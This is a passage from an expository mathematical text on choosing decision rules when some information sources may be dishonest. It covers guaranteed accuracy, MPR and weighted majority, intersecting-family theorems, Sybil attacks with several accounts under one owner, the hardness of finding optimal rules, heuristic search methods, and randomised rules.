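More generally, the ceiling from earlier in the section is the best accuracy that any rule can achieve with such jurors when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each combination of reports could have arisen in two ways, and the best rule picks the more probable one. The sets it picks need not overlap, because a juror outside the set never gets to choose a vote. Against attackers the sets must overlap, and a monotone distribution ensures that they do, so the decision maker then loses no accuracy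 by guarding against every possible attack.

When a question has three or more possible answers, jurors do better than the guarantee. Suppose three jurors are each right with probability 0.7, and a mistaken juror picks one of two wrong answers at random. Two mistaken jurors will sometimes disagree. If the court guesses when all three votes differ, its accuracy rises from 0.784 to about 0.816. Two attackers would report the same wrong answer, so the guarantee stays at 0.784.

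The rule with the best guarantee can also do worse than another rule against weaker attackers. In the earlier example, the three sources are honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If a dishonest source lies only half the time, at random, their reports are correct with probabilities 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Following source 1, which gives the best guarantee, then has an accuracy of 0.900, while majority vote has an accuracy of 0.941. Following source 1 is 0.012 more accurate than majority vote against the worst attack, but 0.041 less accurate against this one. A decision maker who doubts that her attackers can carry out the worst attack could reasonably choose majority vote.

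The two theories also treat prior beliefs about the answer differently. If one option is more likely beforehand to be right, Shapley and Grofman would require a special majority to choose the other. The guarantee does not depend on prior beliefs, because it has to hold for each possible correct answer. If 95% of apps are safe, a user who always installs is right 95% of the time, which is better than a guarantee of 80%, but she installs every piece of malware.

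### Sources more likely dishonest than honest

Weighted majority and MPR differ when a source is honest with probability below one half. Wang and colleagues use the probabilities 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, which give weights of about 0.27, 0.18 and −0.14. The third weight is negative, so a report from source 3 counts against the answer it supports.

Suppose the reports are BAB. Under weighted majority, B's total is 0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13 and A's is 0.18, so the answer is A. If source 3 changes its report to A, B's total becomes 0.27 and A's becomes 0.04, so the answer changes to B. Whenever sources 1 and 2 disagree, the answer is the opposite of source 3's report. This is the reversing rule from the app example. It protects only {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, so its guaranteed accuracy is 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39.

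MPR ignores source 3 and answers B both times. It follows source 1 throughout and guarantees 0.65.

With jurors of these abilities, the negative weight would make sense, because the reversing rule would be right 66.3% of the time, compared with 65% for following the first juror. But an attacker who controls source 3 and knows about the negative weight will tell the truth, because the rule will then count the true report toward the wrong answer.

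The upper limit for these three sources is also 66.3%, but no rule can guarantee it because the more probable sets from the four pairs include both {1}, with probability 0.151, and {2}, with probability 0.122, which have no source in common. This can happen because source 3 makes the distribution non-monotone.

Wang and colleagues assume that the decision maker loses nothing by leaving out sources below one half, and this holds in the example. If source 3's probability of being honest rose from 0.42 to 0.50, no rule's guarantee would fall, because a rule that protects an honest set also protects every larger one. At 0.50 the distribution is monotone and source 3 has a weight of log 1 = 0, so the best rule follows the heavier of the other two sources and guarantees 0.65. No rule can therefore guarantee more than 0.65 when source 3 is at 0.42, and following source 1 achieves 0.65. The same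 argument works for any number of sources below one half, as long as at least one other source is at or above it.

### The same problem in combinatorics

Mathematicians had studied how to find the best intersecting family for independent probabilities long before Muller and colleagues applied the problem to dishonest reports. Fishburn, Frankl and three co-authors posed it in *Probabilities for Intersecting Systems and Random Subsets of Finite Sets* (1986). They pick a random subset of the numbers 1 to n by including each number independently with its own probability, then look for a family of overlapping sets that maximises the chance that the subset contains at least one set in the family. If the numbers are sources and the random subset is the honest sources, this is the chance that at least one set in the family is entirely honest. When that happens, a rule built from the family is sure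 to be right.

They proved that if every source except the best one is honest with probability at most one half, no family of sets does better than the family of all sets that contain the best source. The decision maker should therefore follow that source, and her guarantee is its probability of being honest. This holds even when that probability is below one half, a case that the argument about raising probabilities does not cover.

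*The Suda–Tanaka-Tokushige conjecture for p-biased intersecting families* (Wu and Feng, 2026) extends the theorem so that only the third-highest probability needs to be at most one half, which covers the sources at 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. It also shows that if the third-highest probability is strictly below one half, following a source with the highest probability is the only way to reach the best guarantee. One source should sometimes decide even when the theorems' conditions don't hold. With sources at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the log-odds weights show that the source at 0.8 should decide.

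Filmus (2018), in *Ahlswede–Khachatrian Theorems*, fully solves the case where all sources have the same probability p of being honest, as part of a more general result about sets that share several members. If p is below one half, the best family consists of all the sets that contain one particular source, and its total probability is p. If p is above one half and the number of sources is odd, the best family consists of all the sets that contain a majority of the sources. If p is one half, every set of sources is equally likely to be the honest set, so every maximal intersecting family has a total probability of one half.

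Raising a source's probability of honesty never lowers a rule's guarantee, so that last case implies that any rule that protects one set from each complementary pair guarantees at least 0.5 when every source's probability is at least one half. Wang and colleagues prove this by induction. With the sources at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even the worst of the four maximal families, which follows source 3, guarantees 0.6.

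By Filmus's theorem, if the number of sources is even and p is above one half, the best families contain every set of more than half the sources and exactly one set from each complementary pair of half-size sets. Either set will do, because two half-size sets have no source in common only if they are complements. With four sources, the decision maker could give source 1 the casting vote in every two-against-two split. She could instead choose the set *without* source 1 each time, which amounts to ignoring source 1 and taking a majority of the other three. Both rules guarantee 0.784 when p is 0.7, the same as with three sources, so the fourth adds nothing.

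Filmus also shows that as the number of sources grows without limit, the best guarantee approaches 1 if p is above one half, as in Condorcet's theorem. If p is below one half, the best guarantee stays at p however many sources there are. Wu and Feng (2026), in *A complete solution to the Tokushige measure conjecture and its stability*, add that below one half, any family that comes close to this value must be close to the family of sets that contain one particular source. The decision maker therefore can't approach the best guarantee by pooling many untrustworthy sources.

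Jurors who are right less than half the time differ from sources that are honest less than half the time. If eleven jurors are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a court that does the opposite of what the majority says is right about 75% of the time. With eleven sources that are each *honest* 40% of the time, the best fixed rule follows one of them and guarantees a right answer only 40% of the time. On a question with two answers, tossing a coin would be better, because it is right half the time.

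## Several accounts under one attacker

The log-odds weights of the last section assume that each source is honest or dishonest independently of the others. An attacker can violate this assumption by opening several accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term to the literature in 2002. It describes attacks on networks that store data on several machines in case some are hostile. The extra copies give no protection if one attacker runs all the machines.

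App reviews have the same weakness. Apple (2026) describes bot networks that create fake accounts and generate fake reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report*, Apple blocked more than 1.1 billion fraudulent account creations in 2025 and identified nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews. These figures don't include the fakes that Apple missed. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) found that one attacker's virtual cars could outvote other drivers on the navigation app Waze. In one test, three slow virtual cars kept a false traffic jam on the map for 50 minutes while two others passed at normal speed.

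Douceur argues that a large network can't reliably stop one attacker from running several accounts without a central authority that certifies identities. The network could make each account solve a computational puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could still run ten accounts. All the accounts would also have to solve their puzzles at the same time, because otherwise one computer could solve them one after another. Letting accepted accounts vouch for new ones doesn't help much either, because once an attacker has enough accounts to vouch for one newcomer, those accounts can vouch for any number.

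If each attacker can hold g accounts, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad accounts tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. For example, a majority vote among 101 accounts withstands 50 attackers with one account each, but only five with ten accounts each.

### Coordinated lies and correlated honesty

The model already includes attackers who agree on what to report. Wang and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who are dishonest for different reasons but may still decide to report the same thing. The attack space contains every combination of reports they could send, so a rule that protects an honest set is right whether or not they have talked to each other.

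Common ownership is different because it changes the honesty distribution Φ, as in the earlier table for two reviewers. If one of the owner's two accounts is dishonest, so is the other.

Honesty can also be correlated when every account has a different owner. Suppose sellers of fake reviews target an app 20% of the time. Each reviewer is honest with probability 0.2 when the app is targeted and 0.9 otherwise, and the reviewers are independent within each case. Overall, each reviewer is honest with probability 0.76. If three reviewers with this probability were fully independent, majority vote would have a guarantee of 0.855, the probability that most of them are honest. Here the guarantee is only 0.798, because the reviewers tend to be dishonest at the same time.

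The correlation can also be negative. Attackers with a limited number of accounts may spread them over many decisions, in which case finding one attacker among the sources for a decision makes it less likely that the others are attackers.

### One operator with three accounts

Suppose sources 1 and 2 are independent and each honest with probability 0.8. Sources 3, 4 and 5 are accounts of a single operator, who is honest with probability 0.75, independently of the first two. Only eight honest sets are possible:

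| More probable set | Probability | Complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.48 | nobody | 0.01 |
| {1, 3, 4, 5} | 0.12 | {2} | 0.04 |
| {2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.12 | {1} | 0.04 |
| {1, 2} | 0.16 | {3, 4, 5} | 0.03 |

Under plain majority vote, the operator's three accounts always win if they agree. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 0.75, the probability that the operator is honest. The decision maker would do better following source 1 alone, which guarantees 0.80.

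Weighting each account by its own log-odds doesn't solve the problem. Sources 1 and 2 have weights of 0.602 each, or 1.204 together. The operator's accounts have weights of 0.477 each, or 1.431 together, so they still outvote sources 1 and 2, and the guarantee is still 0.75. With only two accounts, the operator would have a total weight of 0.954, and sources 1 and 2 could outvote them. If the decision maker believed that all five sources were independent, she would calculate a guarantee of 0.917.

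MPR guarantees 0.88. When sources 1 and 2 agree with each other and disagree with the operator, MPR compares 0.16 for {1, 2} with 0.03 for {3, 4, 5} and follows sources 1 and 2. When sources 1 and 2 disagree, it follows whichever of them the operator supports. It therefore protects all four sets on the left of the table, the most any rule can do. In effect, it takes a majority vote among three people, counting the operator once. If the operator opened another 27 accounts, neither the probabilities in the table nor the guarantee would change.

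A dishonest operator could also make the accounts disagree. Suppose A is correct and sources 1 and 2 report A. The operator has account 3 report A and accounts 4 and 5 report B, so {1, 2, 3} report A and {4, 5} report B. Neither group can be the honest set, because the operator's accounts are always honest or dishonest together. Looking up the probability of each group, which is enough under a monotone distribution, therefore gives zero for both. MPR checks every honest set that could have produced the reports, including {1, 2}, which has probability 0.16, and so it answers A.

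All of this assumes that the decision maker knows who owns the accounts. With these numbers, wrongly treating the accounts as independent lowers her guarantee more than wrongly treating them as one person's. If one person owns them and she treats them as independent, her guarantee falls from 0.88 to 0.75. If they are independent and she treats them as one person's, it falls from 0.917 to 0.865, provided she breaks ties in favour of source 1.

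She can't count on the reports to show which accounts share an owner. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a paper about combining reports from AI agents, proves that no method using only the reports can in general distinguish copies from independent agreement. Voting theorists have looked for rules under which cloned voters cannot affect the outcome, and *Safe Voting* (2020) describes the results as mainly impossibility theorems. MPR can discount the operator's extra accounts only because Φ already records that they have one owner.

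de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) study a decision maker who understands each source on its own but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. In the present model, the safest thing for her to do is to follow the source most likely to be honest. Suppose there are three sources, each honest with probability 0.8. Attackers might control exactly two of them 30% of the time, with each pair equally likely, and none of them the rest of the time. Majority vote would then guarantee only 0.70. Following one source guarantees 0.80 whatever the correlation. No fixed rule can guarantee more in every case, because all three accounts might have the same owner, and then nobody would be honest 20% of the time.

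### When the ceiling is out of reach

If the distribution is monotone, some rule always reaches the ceiling, which is the sum of the probabilities of the more probable set in each complementary pair. Without monotonicity, the best guarantee can be far lower.

Suppose exactly one of three sources is honest, and each is equally likely to be. The honest set is then {1}, {2} or {3}, each with probability 1/3. Their complements all have probability zero, so if we take the more probable set from each complementary pair, the probabilities add up to 1. But no two of these sets share a source, so a rule can protect only one of them. The best guarantee is 1/3, which the decision maker gets by picking one source and following it.

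The operator's accounts also make the distribution non-monotone, since {1, 2} has probability 0.16 and the larger set {1, 2, 3} has probability zero. MPR still reaches the ceiling, so monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for MPR to be optimal.

### A weaker condition for MPR

To find a weaker condition, Wang and colleagues introduce a function ψ that gives each set the probability of the most probable honest set inside it:

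$$\psi(H)=\max_{\varnothing\neq H'\subseteq H}\Phi(H').$$

In the operator example, ψ({1, 2, 3}) is 0.16, because {1, 2} is the most probable honest set inside {1, 2, 3}. The values of ψ don't have to add up to 1, so ψ is usually not a probability distribution. (As Wang and colleagues print the definition, H′ can also be empty. This must be a slip, because MPR ignores the empty set. If nobody being honest were the most likely case, every group would get the same score.)

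MPR adopts the answer whose group of supporters has the highest ψ. It protects whichever set in each complementary pair has the higher ψ. The earlier proof for monotone distributions still works with ψ in place of Φ, because adding sources to a set never lowers its ψ. MPR's accuracy is at least the total probability of the sets it protects, even when MPR is not optimal.

MPR reaches the ceiling if the set with the higher ψ is always also the more probable one. This gives Wang and colleagues' sufficient condition. MPR is optimal if, for every set H and its complement H̄,

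$$\psi(H)\ge\psi(\bar H)\quad\text{implies}\quad\Phi(H)\ge\Phi(\bar H).$$

Every monotone distribution satisfies this condition. Under monotonicity, no smaller honest set is more probable than H, so ψ(H) = Φ(H) for every non-empty H.

Some non-monotone distributions satisfy it too. Wang and colleagues give an example with three sources in which MPR guarantees 0.65 by following source 3. The probabilities below have the same total:

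| Protected set | Φ | ψ | Complement | Φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.05 | 0.25 | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0.25 | 0.25 | {2} | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| {2, 3} | 0.15 | 0.20 | {1} | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| {3} | 0.20 | 0.20 | {1, 2} | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The distribution is not monotone, since {3} is more probable than {2, 3}, and {1, 3} is more probable than all three sources together. But in every row the protected set has both the higher ψ and the higher Φ, so MPR is optimal.

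### Where MPR fails

MPR can go wrong when a set scores well only because of a smaller set inside it. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which MPR guarantees 0.5 although following source 3 guarantees 0.6. These probabilities give the same figures:

| Honest set | Probability |
|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 0.4 |
| {1} | 0.3 |
| {3} | 0.2 |
| {1, 2} | 0.1 |

Suppose the reports are AAB. The most probable honest set behind A is {1}, with probability 0.3, and the most probable one behind B is {3}, with probability 0.2. MPR returns A, so it protects {1, 2}, which has probability 0.1, but not {3}, which has probability 0.2.

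MPR answers A to AAB because of the score A gets from {1}, but MPR doesn't protect {1}. When only source 1 is honest, the other two can both report B, and MPR then answers B because {2, 3} has probability 0.4. So answering A to AAB gains nothing when only source 1 is honest. MPR protects only {2, 3} and {1, 2}, which guarantees 0.5. Following source 3 protects {2, 3} and {3}, which guarantees 0.6, the highest possible for this distribution.

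MPR can also be optimal when the condition fails. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the honest set is {1} with probability 0.6 and {3} with probability 0.4. Since {1} is a subset of {1, 2}, ψ({1, 2}) is 0.6, which is higher than the 0.4 for {3}. But {1, 2} has probability zero, so the condition fails. MPR follows source 1 and guarantees 0.6. No rule can do better, because {1} and {3} have no source in common.

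The ceiling in that example is 1, and no rule reaches it. Apart from ties, the condition tests whether *MPR* reaches the ceiling, so it misses cases where MPR is the best available rule but no rule reaches the ceiling.

### Why the best rule is hard to find

If MPR isn't optimal, the decision maker has to search for the intersecting family with the highest total probability. With three sources she compares four families, but for a general distribution over many sources the problem is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues prove this by showing that a quick way to solve it would also be a quick way to find cliques, which is known to be hard. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other.

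The proof turns a network into an honesty distribution. Each line becomes a source, and each point becomes an honest set made up of all the lines that end there. Two of these honest sets share a source exactly when a line joins their points, so a clique becomes an intersecting family.

For example, take four points W, X, Y and Z. Line 1 joins W and X, line 2 joins W and Y, line 3 joins X and Y, and line 4 joins Y and Z. The honest sets are then:

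- {1, 2} for W
- {1, 3} for X
- {2, 3, 4} for Y
- {4} for Z

W, X, Y and Z each have probability 1/4. The sets for W, X and Y all overlap, but the set for Z overlaps only with the set for Y. The best family therefore corresponds to the largest clique, W, X and Y, and has a total probability of 3/4.

A network of N points has a clique of k points exactly when some intersecting family has a total probability of at least k/N. The proof assumes a connected network of at least three points, so that no two points become the same honest set. Wang and colleagues require a total probability of at least 1 − ε, so the allowed error ε should be 1 − k/N. They print ε = k/N, which looks inverted because it would test for a clique of N − k points instead. The proof works with the corrected value.

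The difficulty also depends on how the decision maker describes her beliefs. In the theorem, the input is a list of every honest set with a non-zero probability. If every honest set is possible, 20 sources require a list of more than a million entries. If the sources are independent, she needs only one probability per source, and if each probability is at least one half, she can apply weighted majority without making a list.

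NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, and the operator example shows that the problem can be easy for a particular correlated distribution. The decision maker can translate her problem into one about cliques by drawing each honest set as a point and joining the points whose sets overlap. The best family is then the clique with the greatest total probability, so for a list of moderate length she could use an existing program for finding cliques.

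### Greedy methods and local search

Wang and colleagues propose four quicker methods. Three are greedy, meaning they build a family one honest set at a time and never remove a set once it is added.

The basic greedy method starts with the set of all sources and repeatedly adds the most probable honest set that overlaps with everything chosen so far. In the example where MPR guarantees 0.5, this method adds {2, 3} first. That rules out {1}, so it adds {3} next and reaches the best guarantee of 0.6. MPR still gives credit for {1} after {2, 3} has ruled it out.

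However, an early choice can lower the guarantee. Suppose the honest set is {1} with probability 0.35, {2} with probability 0.33 and {2, 3} with probability 0.32. The basic method adds {1} because it is slightly more likely than the other two sets, and this rules them out. The method then guarantees 0.35, whereas following source 2 guarantees 0.65.

The second method is more cautious. It adds a set only after it has added every larger set that contains it, so no choice forces it to add anything else later. But this means it can't look ahead. Suppose {1} has probability 0.90, {2, 3} has 0.06, and {1, 2} and {1, 3} have 0.02 each. The cautious method has to choose among the pairs before it can consider single sources. It chooses {2, 3}, which rules out {1}, and ends with a guarantee of 0.10, whereas following source 1 would have guaranteed 0.94.

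The third method is meant to avoid both problems. Choosing a candidate set can commit the decision maker to adding other sets, so the method scores each candidate by the average probability of all the sets that would be added, including the candidate itself. In the example just given, choosing {1} also means adding {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The three sets have an average probability of about 0.31, compared with 0.06 for {2, 3}, so the method correctly chooses {1}.

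Averaging can also mislead. Suppose all three sources are honest with probability 0.3, only source 1 is honest with probability 0.5, and only sources 2 and 3 are honest with probability 0.2. Choosing {1} again means adding {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which have probability zero, so the average is only 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The method therefore selects {2, 3}, at 0.2, and ends with a guarantee of 0.5, although following source 1 would guarantee 0.8.

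All three greedy methods are optimal under a monotone distribution. In the basic method, if a set H is more probable than its complement, only a set K that shares no source with H could prevent the method from adding H. But K would lie inside the complement of H, so by monotonicity it would be less probable than H, and the method would have reached H first. The method therefore always adds the more probable set from each complementary pair and reaches the ceiling.

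The other two methods make the same choices as the basic method, apart from ties. If a set overlaps with everything chosen so far, so does every larger set that contains it, and under monotonicity the larger sets are at least as probable. The basic method therefore adds the larger sets first, as the cautious method requires. Once a set is the most probable one available, choosing it commits the decision maker to nothing else, so its average is its own probability.

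The fourth method, local search, starts with a complete family and makes swaps to improve it. To swap in a set H, it removes every set that has no source in common with H and adds their complements, each of which contains H. The remaining sets all overlap with H, so they also overlap with the new sets, and the family is still intersecting. In the example where averaging misleads, the family {2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} guarantees 0.5. Swapping in {1} removes {2, 3} and raises the guarantee to 0.8.

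The method makes the most profitable swap at each step, but it may stop at a family that no single swap improves even though a better one exists. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest swapping in two or more sets at once. With N honest sets, considering k at a time takes on the order of Nᵏ operations per step. For a million honest sets, even pairs would take on the order of a trillion operations per step.

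### How the methods did on random distributions

Wang and colleagues compared majority vote, MPR and the four methods on randomly generated honesty distributions. In one series they varied the number of sources from 3 to 11, with each source's overall probability of honesty p set at 0.5 and then at a higher value (0.65 in the text, 0.6 in the caption). In the other they varied p from 0.4 to 0.8, with 5 sources and then with 11. They stopped at 11 sources because the number of honest sets doubles with each additional source.

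Local search was generally the best method. MPR generally did somewhat worse than the four search methods. Majority vote was clearly the worst, which is unsurprising because it ignores Φ. The differences shrank as p increased. A higher p makes larger honest sets more probable, which brings the distributions closer to monotone ones, where MPR and the greedy methods are all optimal.

Adding sources usually helped when p was well above 0.5, but it made the results worse at p = 0.5. If every honest set were equally probable, every maximal family would guarantee exactly 0.5. Random variation makes some sets more probable than others, and a good method gains by choosing the more probable ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this advantage shrinks as sources are added, and they conjecture that the guarantee approaches 0.5.

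The earlier counts of maximal families help explain the decline. Leaving aside the pair that contains the empty set, there are 8 ways to pick one set from each complementary pair with three sources, and 4 of them give an intersecting family. With five sources, 81 of the 32,768 ways do. With seven, about 1.4 million of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ ways do. As the number of sources grows, it becomes much harder to pick the more probable set from most pairs and still have every two chosen sets overlap.

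Wang and colleagues also tested a rule, found by local search, against attackers who don't always make the worst report. They used 11 sources with p = 0.5 and 5 sources with p = 0.7. The attackers departed from the worst attack with a probability ranging from 0 to 1, either independently or all together. At 0 the accuracy equals the guarantee, and at 1 the decision is always correct because the attackers' reports are as helpful as possible.

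The ranking of the methods may not carry over to real Sybil attacks. At p = 0.5, the simulations draw the probability of the honest set {1, 2} without regard to the probability of {1, 2, 3}. In real attacks, accounts with the same owner are always honest or dishonest together, so most honest sets are impossible. In the operator example, MPR is already optimal, so local search could not improve on it. A better test would generate owners, give each a number of accounts and a probability of honesty, and compare the methods on the resulting distributions.

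## Eleven strangers who cannot be told apart

Finding the best rule is NP-hard for honesty distributions in general, but easy if the decision maker cannot tell her sources apart. In an app store, for example, a rating from the unknown user "Larry182" is worth as much as one from "Bob42". The decision maker may still have beliefs about how many reviewers are honest. Wang and colleagues call an honesty distribution source-uniform if the probability that a given set of sources is the honest one depends only on the set's size.

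Sources are interchangeable, for example, when they are independent and all have the same probability of honesty. Eleven reviewers are also interchangeable if an attacker has picked seven of them at random to bribe, even though their honesty is not independent.

### Majority vote among equals

If all the sources are equal, there seems to be no reason to trust a minority over a majority. A theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 supports this intuition. As Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, explain, majority vote is the only rule for two answers that meets three conditions:

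- Swapping any two people's votes never changes the outcome.
- If everyone switches sides, so does the outcome.
- Extra support never hurts an answer, and it breaks a tie in that answer's favour.

May's conditions concern fairness, not accuracy, but the condition about swapping votes also limits what a rule can guarantee. If a rule treats all sources alike and protects one honest set of a given size, it must protect every set of that size. When the size is half the sources or less, two of those sets have no source in common, and no rule can protect both. A rule that treats all sources alike can therefore protect only honest sets that contain more than half the sources. Majority vote protects every set that large, so no other such rule has a better guarantee.

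However, a rule that treats the sources differently may do better. Wang and colleagues give an example with three sources in which majority vote guarantees 0.55 and another rule guarantees 0.60. These probabilities give the same figures:

| Number of honest sources | Probability of each set | Number of sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |
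| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Majority vote protects the sets of two or three sources, which have a total probability of 0.55. If the decision maker follows source 3 instead, she loses {1, 2}, with probability 0.10, and gains {3}, with probability 0.15, so her guarantee rises to 0.60. Following source 1 or 2 would work equally well, since each source is honest 60% of the time. Log-odds weights don't lead her to this rule, because they are equal here and equal weights give majority vote.

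Majority vote does badly here because having exactly one honest source (probability 0.45) is more likely than having exactly one liar (0.30). It is optimal if, for every number k below half, exactly k liars are at least as likely as exactly k honest sources. However the sources are divided into two sets, majority vote protects the larger set, which under this condition is at least as likely to be the honest one.

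### The Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem

To beat majority vote, a rule has to protect some honest sets that contain less than half the sources. The Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem limits how many it can protect. Take a collection of sets that each contain k of the n sources, where k is at most half of n, and suppose that every two sets in it overlap. The collection can't be larger than the one made up of all the sets of size k that contain one chosen source. That collection has

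$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

members, which is a fraction k/n of all the sets of size k. With eleven sources, a rule can therefore protect at most 120 of the 330 sets of four. Ellis, Kalai and Narayanan (2017), in *On Symmetric Intersecting Families*, also state that when k is below half of n, the only way to reach the maximum is to choose one source and take every set that contains it.

Gyula Katona found a short proof in 1972. He seats the eleven sources around a table in random order and considers the eleven blocks of four neighbours. If a rule protects one of these blocks, any other block it protects must overlap the first, so it must start or end at one of the three gaps between the first block's members. At each gap, the block that ends there and the block that starts there have no source in common, so the rule can protect at most one of them. The rule therefore protects at most three blocks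 besides the first, or four of the eleven. Since every set of four is equally likely to be seated as a block, the rule protects at most 4/11 of all sets of four.

Wang and colleagues use the theorem to find the best rule for a source-uniform distribution. For each size below half the number of sources, an optimal rule protects either no honest set of that size or every such set that contains one chosen source.

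All sets of size k are equally likely, and so are all their complements. Protecting a set of size k instead of its complement therefore changes the decision maker's guarantee by the same amount whichever set she picks. If the swap raises her guarantee, she should make it for as many sets as the theorem allows. But if she protects a small set, she must also protect every larger set that contains it, even where that lowers her guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of sets she protects, as a share of the theorem's maximum, never falls as the set size increases towards half the group, so she only has to decide at which size to start protecting sets.

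The paper states this result for *any* optimal rule, which is too strong. If every honest set is equally likely, every maximal family guarantees one half, including families that don't have this form. The proof does show that at least one optimal rule has this form.

To apply such a rule, the decision maker chooses a source and a threshold t, and then proceeds as follows:

1. If the chosen source's answer has at least t supporters, counting the source itself, adopt that answer.
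2. Otherwise, adopt any answer that has more than n − t supporters.
3. If there is none, answer anything.

With t = 1, she follows the chosen source. The highest useful threshold is half the number of sources, rounded up, which gives majority vote with the chosen source breaking ties. With eleven sources, she has only six thresholds to compare.

### The best fixed rule for eleven sources

Wang and colleagues work through an example with eleven sources. All eleven are honest with probability 0.12, each set of ten is the honest set with probability 0.05, and each set of four is the honest set with probability 0.001. There are 11 sets of ten and 330 sets of four, so the probabilities add up to 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.33 = 1. These probabilities could arise if an attacker bribes seven of the sources with probability 0.33, and at most one source is dishonest otherwise.

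| Threshold t | Protected sets of four | Protected sets of ten | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (follow the chosen source) | 120 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 120 | 11 | 0.79 |
| 5 or 6 (6 is majority vote) | 0 | 11 | 0.67 |

Majority vote is right whenever at least ten sources are honest, but seven attackers can always outvote four honest sources. If she lowers the threshold to four, she also protects the 120 sets of four that contain the chosen source, which adds 0.12. Lowering it to one subtracts 0.05, because she then follows the chosen source even when it is the only liar.

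The best fixed rule therefore guarantees 0.79. With a threshold of four, she adopts the chosen source's answer if at least three others agree with it, and at least eight sources must agree to overrule it.

### Favouring one stranger

She has to settle on one stranger, though any of the eleven would do equally well and it seems odd to give one such influence when nothing distinguishes that stranger from the other ten. She has to do so because any two sets of four that contain source 1 overlap, but a set that contains source 1 may not overlap with a set that contains source 2.

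Some fixed rules also let a minority win without favouring anyone. Bartholdi and colleagues replace May's condition about swapping votes with a weaker form of equality, under which every voter has the same role. This excludes a rule that always follows one person. Suppose nine voters live in three counties of three, each county elects a representative by majority vote, and the representatives then decide by majority vote. Four voters can win if two live in one county and two in another, yet no voter has a special position.

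The decision maker could number the eleven sources from 0 to 10 around a circle and protect the set {0, 1, 4, 6} and its ten rotations. The members of {0, 1, 4, 6} include pairs at every possible distance on the circle, from one place to five. Any rotation of the set therefore moves at least one member to where another was, so every two of the eleven sets overlap. She can also protect every set of ten sources and the set of all eleven.

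This rule gives every source the same role, but it protects only 11 sets of four instead of 120. Its guarantee is 0.681, barely better than majority vote, and no other fixed rule with equal roles does better in this example. Ellis and colleagues show that, in general, overlapping families that give every source the same role are much smaller than the Erdős–Ko–Rado maximum unless the sets contain nearly half the sources. Bartholdi and colleagues also prove that under equal roles no winning group can be smaller than the square root of the number of voters. They leave open how equal roles relate to resistance to manipulation.

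She can treat the strangers equally in a simpler way by drawing the favoured source by lot after the reports arrive. Her guarantee is still 0.79. When four sources are honest, she draws an honest one with probability 4/11, which contributes 0.33 × 4/11 = 0.12, the same as before.

The draw also makes her choice unpredictable, even to an attacker who knows that she will draw lots. If she always favoured the earliest reviewer, an attacker could make sure to review first. The reviewers would then no longer be interchangeable, and the calculation would be wrong.

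### Choosing an answer by lot

She can do better still by drawing lots among answers instead of sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that she list every answer with at least four supporters and pick one at random, with equal chances. If ten or eleven sources are honest, only the correct answer can have four supporters. If four are honest, the correct answer is on the list, and the seven attackers can add at most one more, so she is right at least half the time. Her guarantee is

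$$0.12 + 11\times 0.05 + 330\times 0.001\times 0.5 = 0.835.$$

(Wang and colleagues print 0.5 for 0.05 in this sum, but their total is correct.)

If all seven attackers report the same wrong answer, drawing a source at random gives that answer a 7/11 chance of being chosen. Drawing an answer at random gives it only a 1/2 chance, because supporters beyond the fourth don't raise it further.

No rule can guarantee more than 0.835 here. To see why, let x(H) be the lowest probability of a correct decision that the attackers can force when H is the honest set. If H and K have no source in common, then

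$$x(H)+x(K)\le 1.$$

If everyone in H reports A and everyone in K reports B, her chances of answering A and of answering B can't add up to more than 1. For each set of four, there are 35 other sets of four that share no source with it. Averaging the inequality over all these pairs shows that the average of x over the sets of four is at most one half, so together they contribute at most 0.165.

Drawing lots can't help under a monotone distribution, because MPR already reaches the upper limit set by the complementary pairs, and no draw can exceed it. In the eleven-source example the limit is 1, but the best fixed rule reaches only 0.79 because many of the more probable sets conflict. A draw lets her divide her chances between conflicting sets instead of giving some of them up.

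If she uses a random draw, the number of possible answers also matters. In the three-source example with only two possible answers, she could accept a unanimous answer and toss a coin otherwise. This guarantees 0.25 + 0.30/2 + 0.45/2 = 0.625, better than the 0.60 from following one source. With three possible answers, two attackers can each report a different wrong answer. Her chances of choosing correctly under three honest sets with no sources in common then add up to at most 1, and the best guarantee is again 0.60.

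Wang and colleagues leave a general theory of randomised rules to future work. They propose giving each honest set a weight, subject to conditions they don't specify. For a question with two answers, the inequality above is the only condition needed, provided that all weights lie between 0 and 1. When the reports split the sources into two groups, each answer needs a probability at least as large as the largest weight of any honest set within the group supporting it. The two largest weights belong to sets with no source in common, so they add up to at most 1, and the decision maker can give both answers the probability they need.

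Finding the best weights is then a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently even when the list of possible honest sets is long. So when there are two answers, the best randomised rule is easier to find than the best fixed rule.

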